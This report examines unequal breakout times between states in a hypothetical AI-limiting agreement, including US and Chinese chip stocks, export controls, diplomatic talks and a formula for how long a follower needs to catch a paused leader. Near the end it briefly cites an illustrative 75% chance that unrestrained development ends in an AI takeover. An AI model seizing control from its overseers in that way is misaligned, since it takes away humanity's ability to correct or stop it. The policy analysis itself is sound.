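# Unequal Breakout Times Between Parties to an AI Agreement

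## What is a breakout time, and how can it differ between states?

Breakout time is an arms control term for the time a state needs, from the moment it starts to violate an agreement, to reach the capability the agreement is meant to prevent. Nuclear negotiations made the term common. Negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran wanted to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. In an agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI), the forbidden capability would be an AI system that is dangerous in itself or one that would give its owner a decisive advantage over other states.

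States that signed an agreement to limit AI development would have different breakout times. One might need weeks and another years, because they differ in computer chips, chip factories, research knowledge and people. It is still an open question whether an agreement can hold between such unequal parties. No states have yet signed one, so the evidence comes from measurements of each country's resources, formal models, written proposals and the record of older arms treaties.

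### When an answer comes in time

A rival's long breakout time is useful because it leaves room to react, and two delays eat into that room. Detection time runs from the start of a violation until the other party knows of it. Response time runs from that knowledge until an answer takes effect, whether the answer is sanctions, sabotage of the offending project or a crash programme of one's own. The answer is timely if

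detection time + response time < the rival's breakout time.

A state's response window is its rival's breakout time minus its own response time. If the state detects a violation within that window, it can still respond in time. The breakout margin is the response window minus the detection time, and a negative margin means the response comes too late.

In a hypothetical example, state A could break out in 2 months and state B in 36. Each needs 3 months to detect a violation by the other and 1 month to respond.

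| In months | Rival's breakout time | Own response time | Response window | Detection time | Breakout margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B watching A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| A watching B | 36 | 1 | 35 | 3 | +32 |

B learns of A's violation a month after A has finished, and B's response takes effect a month after that. A detects B's violation in month 3 and has its response in place by month 4, 32 months before B would finish. B, the slower state, is the exposed one even though it has less power to do harm, because a state is protected by how long its rival takes to break out, and A can do so quickly.

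B's own breakout time does not affect B's margin. If B acquired more chips and cut its breakout time from 36 months to 2, its margin against A would stay at minus 2 months, while A's margin against B would fall from plus 32 months to minus 2. Neither state could then respond in time if the other broke out. If both breakout times were 6 months, both margins would be plus 2 months. Equal breakout times are therefore a safeguard only if each is longer than the other side's detection and response times combined.

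The example also somewhat favors B by giving both states the same response time. A month might be enough to impose sanctions, but if B could respond only by building the forbidden system itself, its response time would be its own breakout time of 36 months, and its margin against A would drop to minus 37 months. A could respond the same way within 2 months and would keep a margin of plus 31 months. A shorter breakout time therefore helps a state both when it cheats and when it retaliates in kind.

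A state has a different breakout time for each way it could cheat. It might expel the inspectors and use every chip it owns, which is fast but immediately obvious. Or it might use only covert compute, meaning AI computing capacity on chips that it has not declared and inspectors have not found. That is slower, but the other side may not notice for a long time. Suppose A's breakout time of 2 months assumes that it uses its whole stock. If it does so openly, B needs no time to detect the breakout, and B's margin is plus 1 month. If A instead uses a hidden tenth of the stock, and the time grows in proportion, A needs 20 months and B has 19 months to find out. Real projects will not scale so neatly, because some steps take the same time however many chips a state has. Still, an agreement has to leave the watching party a positive margin on whichever route is worst for that party. The table assumes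 a bad route for B, in which A moves at full speed and stays hidden for three months.

### Breakout to what?

The definition speaks of reaching "the capability that the agreement exists to prevent", and people mean two different things by that.

Breakout may mean reaching a fixed danger threshold, such as an AI system that can carry out AI research without human help. This threshold does not depend on what the rival does. A state's breakout time then depends on how far its best model is from the threshold and how fast the state can close the gap.

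Or they may mean the rival's frontier, the most capable model the other side has. In this sense, a state breaks out when it passes its rival, even if neither is close to a system that could do great harm. The leader, the state with the most capable AI, is already ahead, and any further progress widens its lead. The follower, the state behind it, must first match the leader. The time this would take if the leader stood still is the follower's catch-up time, a special kind of breakout time.

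Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they thought the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are catch-up times for developers who have signed no agreement and so violate none. Scher and colleagues said it was unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans, but thought that another few years of progress like the last five might well be enough. They cited experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

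The two meanings can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose the follower is six months behind and, once it reaches the leader's current frontier, advances at the leader's pace. If the danger threshold is one month beyond that frontier, the leader's breakout time to the threshold is 1 month and the follower's is 7. With the detection and response times from the example above, the follower's margin is minus 3 months and the leader's is plus 3. If the threshold is instead five years beyond the frontier, the breakout times are 60 and 66 months, and the margins are plus 56 for the follower and plus 62 for the leader. The six-month gap then hardly matters for safety, but it would matter just as much as before to a government that fears its rival will be ahead.

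People who worry about losing control of an AI system will define breakout time by the danger threshold and care little about who crosses it, while those who worry about domination by another state will define it by the frontier. Governments may well have both worries, and an argument that eases one may not address the other.

### What sets the time

A state's breakout time depends mainly on six factors. A state that already holds many AI chips can begin a large training run immediately, while a state with few must first buy, smuggle or make them. A state's chip factories determine how quickly it can add to its stock after other countries stop selling to it. Rented compute in foreign data centres can replace chips at home until the owner or the owner's government cuts off access. Better training methods produce more capability from the same number of chips. Experienced researchers and engineers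 lose less time to failed runs and bad ideas. Finally, a state that starts with a more capable model has less progress left to make.

A starting model that writes code and runs experiments also helps to build its successor, whereas a stock of enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin any faster. The last stretch to a dangerous system may therefore go faster than the stretch before it, and a state that stops four-fifths of the way there could have much less than a fifth of the total time left. The inputs can also substitute for one another. A state with a strong model and few chips may have the same breakout time as a state with a weaker model and twice as many chips, so counting chips alone will not show which state is closer to a dangerous system.

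### Two proposals

Two detailed proposals serve as reference cases below. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wrote the older one in November 2025. They proposed halting progress toward artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to build it safely. They accepted that this could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, governed through an executive council. The coalition would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP), and would have to approve and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also locate existing AI chips, move them to monitored facilities, track new ones as they leave the factory, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or makes verification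 harder. It would sanction violators and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. The limits on training and research are meant to keep breakout times long, and the monitoring is meant to keep detection times short. Scher and colleagues believed the scheme would have been technically sufficient at the time, but warned that further advances in AI could weaken it. They conceded that the political will did not exist, and listed the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks.

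The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published the other proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Like the MIRI draft, Plan A comes from a private research group and would rely on limits on compute. The later comparison of caps covers how the two proposals' limits differ and how they would affect breakout times.

### Where the diplomacy stands

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but they have not agreed on any limits.

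The talks grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement on 24 September that the two sides had discussed AI during their eighth round of trade consultations. That same week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes the White House's version, which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI and promises a next meeting by November. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches it on the dialogue, the channel and the date. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's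 science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

In early November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to compare their methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

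Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the interview and his statement the same day that he opposes strong regulation of AI. The most definite result was on military use, where Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in major decisions involving AI. Reuters' account, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentioned neither a limit on AI development nor a separate session of the new dialogue. The presidents expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

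The incident channel has very little effect on breakout. It could help one government learn sooner of an accident that the other wants to report, but a government secretly breaking an agreement would have no reason to use it. The channel therefore doesn't shorten the time it takes to detect a violation. While no limits are in place, there is also no violation to detect.

American export policy has more direct effects. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, as AsiaOne also reported. To the extent that the restrictions work, they lengthen China's breakout time without changing the American one. They push China toward B's position in the two-state example, where B's margin depends entirely on how fast its rival can move.

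## How far apart are the United States, China and other states?

Outsiders can roughly estimate three of the factors that determine a state's breakout time: the AI chips it already has, the chips its factories make each year and the chips it rents in other countries. The United States is far ahead of China on the first two. China would lose more than the United States if states could no longer rent chips abroad.

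Most of the numbers come from two counts. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips have ended up. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up the chips that China has bought, smuggled, made and rented. In September 2026, Epoch AI also forecast that year's chip output for Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and Huawei, its main Chinese rival. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022.

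| Input | United States | China | Source and date | When it helps a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | 72% of AI compute since 2022 | About 10% | Epoch AI, October 2026 | At once |
| Chips made per year | 23 million H100-equivalents (Nvidia, mostly made in Taiwan) | 0.88 million (Huawei) | Epoch AI, forecast for 2026 | After months, or years if the factory does not exist yet |
| Chips rented abroad | No estimate | About 1 million H100-equivalents (range 0.6 to 1.8 million) | ChinaTalk, before the US rule of November 2026 | At once, until the host or its supplier cuts access |

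### Chips already in place

On the first day of a breakout, a state could use its installed chips for a forbidden training run or to run many copies of a model that does AI research. Based on Epoch AI's figures for each country's share of computing power, the United States has about seven times as much as China.

Private companies own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a company based in one country may build its data centres in another. The chips that Epoch AI lists as Chinese belong to companies based in China, not necessarily to the state. A government planning a breakout would first have to persuade or force these companies to hand over chips that paying customers are using. Nobody knows how long that would take in the United States or China.

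ChinaTalk estimates that the AI chips inside China amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies made about half of them, and the rest are split almost evenly between legal purchases and smuggling. The smuggled share is the weakest part of the estimate, with a central figure of 452,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 193,500 to more than 1.3 million. Epoch AI's central figure is higher, at 660,000 through 2025, or roughly a third of the compute it thinks China has. Some smuggled chips may be hard to use in large clusters because Nvidia would not service them.

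Counts of AI chips go out of date quickly. ChinaTalk compared China's holdings with a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, but Nvidia alone was on course to add 23 million in 2026.

China could also enlarge its stock of chips at short notice. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these chips would add a third to the stock that ChinaTalk counted inside China. Beijing therefore controls at least part of the limit on China's chip supply, and a government preparing to break out would presumably lift that limit first.

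China seems to be shorter of AI chips than of data centres to put them in. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity by the end of 2026 at over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States. The United States therefore has a little over twice China's data-centre capacity, but seven times its AI compute. The capacity figures include all data centres, many of which could not power or cool AI servers, and the paper notes that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

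### Why one site does not stand for a country

The best-documented Chinese site is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. For Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment on and around the buildings to estimate how much power the servers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were installed. They estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

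The 7% figure understates China's position relative to the United States. Horinger had used only about 11% of the Ascend 910C chips (Huawei's main model of 2025) that Huawei had sold, and Cottier and Bye thought two other Chinese sites probably matched or slightly exceeded Horinger. By ChinaTalk's total, Horinger holds under 5% of the compute inside China. Colossus 2, at 14 times Horinger's size, has more than half as much compute as the whole of China. The gap between the largest sites is about twice the gap between the countries because China has spread its chips more thinly.

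Which gap matters depends on how a state would break out. A single very large training run works best on chips with fast links between them, so the size of the largest site could be the limit. If the state could split the run between sites, or mainly needed to run many copies of a model it already had, the national total of chips would matter more.

As of May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large clusters and China had 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, warned readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

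New sites would come too late for a fast breakout. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, buildings on the Horinger campus took about two years on average to go from the start of shell construction to full operation. Another building is already built and should start operating in December 2026. The only one still under construction should follow in early 2028 and bring the campus to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

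### Factories

Huawei was due to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and Nvidia 5.9 million. Each Nvidia chip is also much faster, so Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's chips would have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of its estimate.

China's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 would use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half would use slower memory, and the rest would use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expected the stockpile to run out during 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible,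 its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon with light, is the slower problem to solve. Export controls keep the most advanced machines out of China, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese versions will be ready before 2030. Until then, SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, can fit only about half as many transistors in the same area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's.

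These ratios matter most in a race for the frontier. For a fixed danger threshold, the absolute amount of compute matters more, and China's could grow a great deal while its share stays small. In an optimistic calculation, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but six to ten times all the compute ChinaTalk found in China. If 10 million H100-equivalents were enough to reach the threshold in a few weeks, the United States having 100 million would do little for anyone's safety.

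Chip factories would add little to a breakout in its first months. Epoch AI's model allows five months from the start of a silicon wafer to a finished chip, and Cottier and Bye allow another four from sale to operation. A chip begun on the first day would start operating about nine months later. Huawei has little surplus to draw on in the meantime. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company could not meet demand at home.

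The American lead in production also depends on other countries. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, with memory largely from South Korea. China supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and has about 90% of the rare earths they need, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Even so, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China was 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply. A state that already has a large stock of chips installed, however, could finish a short breakout without receiving any new ones.

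### Export controls and rented chips

American export controls account for much of the gap. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with two models for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but nearly the same arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 155,000 H100-equivalents of these before the United States restricted them too in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H200 but very fast memory. China bought around 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but this probably understates their value for a breakout that consists mostly of running finished models, because ChinaTalk thinks an H20 may do that better than an H100.

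Looser export controls could close part of the gap quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

For years the export controls restricted where chips went but largely ignored who used them, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's central estimate of this remote access is about 1 million H100-equivalents, over a third of the 2.8 million it thinks China can use in total. The largest share is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have in Johor. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays.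 That seems too cautious, because the fast links a training run needs are all between chips inside the data centre, and the user's distance from it matters much less.

The November 2026 rule targets this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that since 19 November suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also extends licensing to advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the government's announcement, says the rule is meant to stop buyers from using data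 centres in third countries to get around the existing controls. How much compute China will lose depends on how many licences Washington grants and how well it can identify the data centres' tenants.

In a breakout, rented chips are useful until someone notices and turns them off. In the earlier example, detection takes three months and response takes one, so a state could use the chips for four months. That could matter a great deal if the state needed only four months to break out, but very little if it needed two years. A host that checks its customers could shorten the period.

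Huawei's chips are the obvious replacement, but training a model on them has proved difficult. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train its R2 model on them, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei designed one version of its newer Ascend 950 chip for running finished models, particularly the stage in which a model reads its input, because that stage can use slower memory. Chinese developers now use more domestic chips, though they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. Chinese developers may also be making progress with training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. If China can train frontier models on its own hardware,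 cutting off foreign chips will slow a breakout but not prevent it.

### The gap between models

The American seven-to-one advantage in compute has produced a far smaller advantage in results. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average. It used scores from many different tests to put models on one scale, then measured the time between the first American model to reach a given level and the first Chinese model to match it. For example, Egan (2025) noted in *Global Compute and National Security* that DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance.

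A seven-month gap is smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. Egan cites research finding that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. On that trend alone, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would need nearly three halvings, or about 22 months, to match the leader's model. The gap is smaller partly because no company trains on a whole country's chips, and American companies use many of theirs to serve customers. Chinese developers also learn from American methods and models.

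The lag in normal times could understate the gap in a breakout, because the United States could move chips from customers to the forbidden project and has far more of them to move. The measured lag also covers only released models, and the best models inside the laboratories may be further apart or closer together. Finally, it describes a follower chasing a leader that keeps moving, so it does not measure catch-up time.

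### Suppliers, hosts and states with few chips

Some states have few AI chips but control parts of the chip supply chain that everyone else needs. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors, and a teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC's silicon even in Huawei's 910C, which also had memory from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and tools. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* gives export growth of 62% for Taiwan and 105% for South Korea in the first two months of 2026, compared with a year earlier.

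Supplier states can do more to slow a long breakout than a short one. An embargo stops new chips and leaves installed ones running, so it would barely slow a state that could finish in two months with the chips it already had. It might force a state that needed two years of factory output to give up. The suppliers therefore have more leverage over China than over the United States, at least once a breakout is under way.

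Their governments may not control the companies, either. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where a company has its headquarters from where the work happens. Switzerland has nine positions in the AI supply chain through its companies and one through its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four through its territory. They warn that neither connection on its own gives a government control.

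In principle, a supplier could also keep the chips it makes. Nvidia's 2026 output works out at about 1.9 million H100-equivalents a month, slightly more than the total stock ChinaTalk found in China. Taiwan could therefore nominally match China's stock by withholding one month's production. It would still need memory, servers, power and a strong model to start from, and it would be taking chips from the United States, which it relies on for its defence. This is a remote possibility, but it shows how fast a state's position could change.

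The Gulf states are in the opposite position, hosting many chips that others design and often control. Egan described the American deals of May 2025, including a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year for the United Arab Emirates. If those chips were B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, a year's deliveries would equal 1.25 million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of the stock inside China. These were plans, and the two sides were still working out security measures in July 2025.

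A host government could send soldiers to seize the chips in a data centre and have the hardware within days. But the owner might have locked the machines remotely, and the government would get no more shipments or repairs. It would also need people who could train a frontier model. An agreement that counted chips by their owner's nationality would miss this risk, while one that counted them by location would make the Emirates look closer to a breakout than they are.

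Some countries have good researchers but little compute. Germany, France and Japan used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, but by May 2025 Epoch AI found that they played only a marginal role in AI clusters. To break out, such a state would have to buy or rent nearly all the compute it needed, mostly from American companies, which would probably attract attention.

### From chips to months

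Epoch AI and ChinaTalk count chips, but the parties to an agreement need estimates in months. Converting chips to months requires knowing how much compute it would take to get from today's models to the forbidden capability, which nobody knows.

If the entire American stock of chips could complete a breakout in two months, and the time needed were inversely proportional to the number of chips, China would need 14 months at a seven-to-one disadvantage. ChinaTalk's 90% range for China's compute runs from about two-thirds of its central estimate to 1.7 times it. With the same spread, the ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 11, and China's time from 8 to 22 months. Immature software and a weaker starting model would lengthen that time, but Huawei's factories would shorten it, since they could increase the stock inside China by about half in a year.

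It is fairly safe to say that the United States could break out faster than China, probably several times faster. The figures don't show whether that means two months against fourteen or two years against ten. The order of the states behind China is doubtful. A Gulf state that seized its data centres might have more chips than Germany or Japan but fewer people able to use them. All of these states would probably need years to break out unless someone gave or sold them a model close to the frontier.

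## How long would a trailing state need to catch a leader that has stopped?

If the United States stopped developing AI, China would probably need longer to catch up than the roughly seven months by which its models trail. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. If those stopped improving, the developers would have less left to learn from them each month and would have to close the rest of the gap through their own research.

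The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turned this argument into a formula and later built a game on it to study whether states would keep an agreement.

### The formula

Gan puts capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, an AI system can automate the engineering work of machine learning. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The gap, G, is the distance between leader and follower on this scale.

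The follower moves up the scale in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. The rest comes from diffusion, the progress that a follower gets from the leader's ideas and models through publication, copying or theft. Diffusion closes a fixed share, d, of the gap each month, so that

follower's speed = a + dG.

The gap G stays constant as long as the leader moves at the same speed as the follower. The raw lead is the number of months the follower needs to cover that gap at its current speed, a + dG, which is G/(a + dG).

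When the leader halts, every step the follower takes makes the gap smaller. Own research still adds a each month, but diffusion now closes a share of a shrinking gap. After t months the remaining gap is

(G + a/d)e<sup>−dt</sup> − a/d,

where G is the gap at the moment of the halt. Setting this to zero gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/d, with u = dG/a.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. The catch-up time divided by the raw lead is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which depends only on u. With no diffusion, this quotient is 1, so the catch-up time equals the raw lead. The quotient rises as the follower depends more on diffusion. A follower that did no research of its own would keep getting closer to the leader but never catch up.

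### Working backwards from a year

Calculating a catch-up time with the formula requires knowing how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Nobody has measured that, so Gan calculated how much diffusion would make two estimates from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) consistent. The estimates were that the United States leads China by about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

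| Raw lead | Catch-up time ÷ raw lead | u | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress at the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

In the six-month case, if the gap at the halt is 100 points, the follower at first gains almost 17 points a month, about 13 from diffusion and a little over 3 from its own research. After six months the gap is down to 31 points and diffusion adds only 4 points a month, so the follower needs another six months to close the rest. After nine months the gap is 12 points, and the follower's own research supplies two-thirds of its progress.

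### Is a year about right?

The lead is the better-supported of the two estimates. Epoch AI puts it at an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months on average. This compares types of release, not countries, though Chinese companies make many of the open models. With a seven-month lead and a one-year catch-up time, diffusion's share would be about 70%.

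The AI Futures Project's catch-up time is a judgement, and the group did not show a calculation for it. Its reason was that much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in America and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The group called its proposals tentative and had spent less than a week on them.

Past data can't settle the question, because the leader has never stopped. If a follower stays seven months behind a moving leader, we can infer its total speed, a + dG, but not how much of that speed comes from diffusion, dG. A follower six months behind would take a little over eight months to catch up if diffusion had supplied half its progress, and more than 15 months if it had supplied 90%.

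The MIRI proposal's estimate of the catch-up time was only around six months. For a follower six months behind, the formula gives that result only if diffusion contributes nothing, which is hard to believe. For a follower four months behind, the same estimate implies a diffusion share of 58%, so it is not absurd.

The difference matters if both states have stopped under an agreement and the follower secretly starts again. In the earlier example, detection took three months and the response took one. A leader that responds by restarting its own programme would have eight months to spare if the follower needs a year to catch up, but only two if it needs six months. Gan's follower works at full speed, so a hidden project with fewer chips would take longer and give the leader more time.

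### Adding faster chips and better models

So far the follower's own research has moved at a constant speed. In Gan's full version it accelerates, for two reasons. Compute doubles every six months, and better models make research more productive, until at the top of the scale the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the bottom. Gan also assumes that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its speed. The follower's progress becomes

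own research at the start × growth in research capacity × productivity of its current model + dG.

Under these assumptions, research capacity doubles once a year. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so the later a follower breaks out, the less time it needs to catch up.

Gan fitted this version to the same six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time. In the fitted model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. That share hardly changes if the leader takes 36 months to climb from 0 to 1 at full speed, instead of the 18 months Gan adopted from the AI Futures Project. Both versions of the 81% figure depend on the same estimate of the catch-up time, so their agreement is no evidence that the estimate is right.

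The fit also implies an oddly low speed for the follower's own research, only 13% of what the leader would reach with an equally good model on the same date. If quadrupling compute doubles speed, the leader could match that speed with 1.7% of its compute. China has about 14% of American compute, so by the same rule it should reach 38% of the American speed.

Gan considered followers that do more of their own research, with the lead still at six months. A follower at 27% of the leader's research speed catches up in 9.1 months, and one at 42% in 7.6 months. China at 38% would therefore need about eight months. Poor training chips and immature software would slow it down, and it may devote a smaller fraction of its chips to research than the United States does. A year still looks somewhat long if Gan's assumption about compute is right. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the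 leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, because it would use today's larger stock of chips to make the progress that the leader made with fewer.

Theft could shorten the time much more. In the formula, diffusion is gradual and tapers off as the follower catches up, but a spy who copied the leader's best model would close the gap in a day. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide only while the follower has not obtained that model. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a foreign state. A leader that has halted also gives thieves an unchanging target, although it could use the pause to improve its security.

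### A leader that slows down

A leader might slow its research instead of stopping it. Suppose it advances at speed v. The gap then changes by v − a − dG each month and settles where these terms cancel, at

G = (v − a)/d.

If v is at least as large as a, the follower never overtakes the leader, because diffusion fades as the follower gets close and its own research is no faster than the leader's. If v is smaller than a, the follower eventually passes the leader, unless the leader reaches the top of the scale first.

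In the six-month example, *a* is about a fifth of the leader's original speed. A leader that slowed to half speed would stay ahead indefinitely, but its lead would shrink. If it later stopped completely, the time the follower would need to catch up would have fallen from 12 months toward about 7. A leader that slowed to a tenth of its original speed would lose its lead after about 16 months, only four months later than if it had stopped completely.

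Gan also expressed the threshold as a share of compute. At full speed, his leader puts half its compute into making models more capable. It can cut that share to about 0.86% without ever being behind, because the follower's own research is slow and large cuts in compute cause much smaller cuts in speed. At 0.5%, with a quarter of its compute on safety research, the leader loses its lead after about 20 months. But if the follower has a seventh of the leader's compute and uses it equally well, the threshold rises to about 7%, so a government that relied on the 0.86% figure could unexpectedly lose its lead.

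Staying ahead is also weak evidence that a leader is safe from a rival. In one of Gan's simulations, a leader that puts 5% of its compute into capability research keeps its lead throughout, but at one point the follower would need only 4.5 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If the leader instead puts in the smallest share that preserves its lead, that time falls almost to zero.

### How the leader could gain time

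A leader could try to lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower's own research, for example with export controls on chips, or by reducing diffusion with better security. Gan tested three such changes in the full version of the model, each starting from the same gap.

| Change | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses as long as it can while staying ahead |
|---|---|---|
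| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Speed of the follower's own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

The catastrophe figures are much less certain than the estimates in months. Gan started from the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% chance that a full-speed American climb ends in an AI takeover, which becomes an 80% chance of catastrophe when the follower is also racing. He also assumed that the danger ends for everyone when the first state reaches the top of the scale. If the follower's climb stays dangerous after that, the chance of catastrophe with the 12-month pause is 94% instead of 29%.

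Halving diffusion adds the most time in the table, but it is also a larger cut than cutting own research by a quarter. In the simple formula, a small percentage cut in own research adds time in proportion to the raw lead, and the same cut in diffusion adds time in proportion to the catch-up time minus the raw lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months, and halving either adds a little over four months. If the catch-up time were still 12 months, a small cut in diffusion would add twice as much time as an equal cut in own research with a four-month lead, and half as much with an eight-month lead.

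However, equal cuts may not be equally hard to make. If quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, a government would have to take away 44% of the follower's research compute to slow that research by a quarter.

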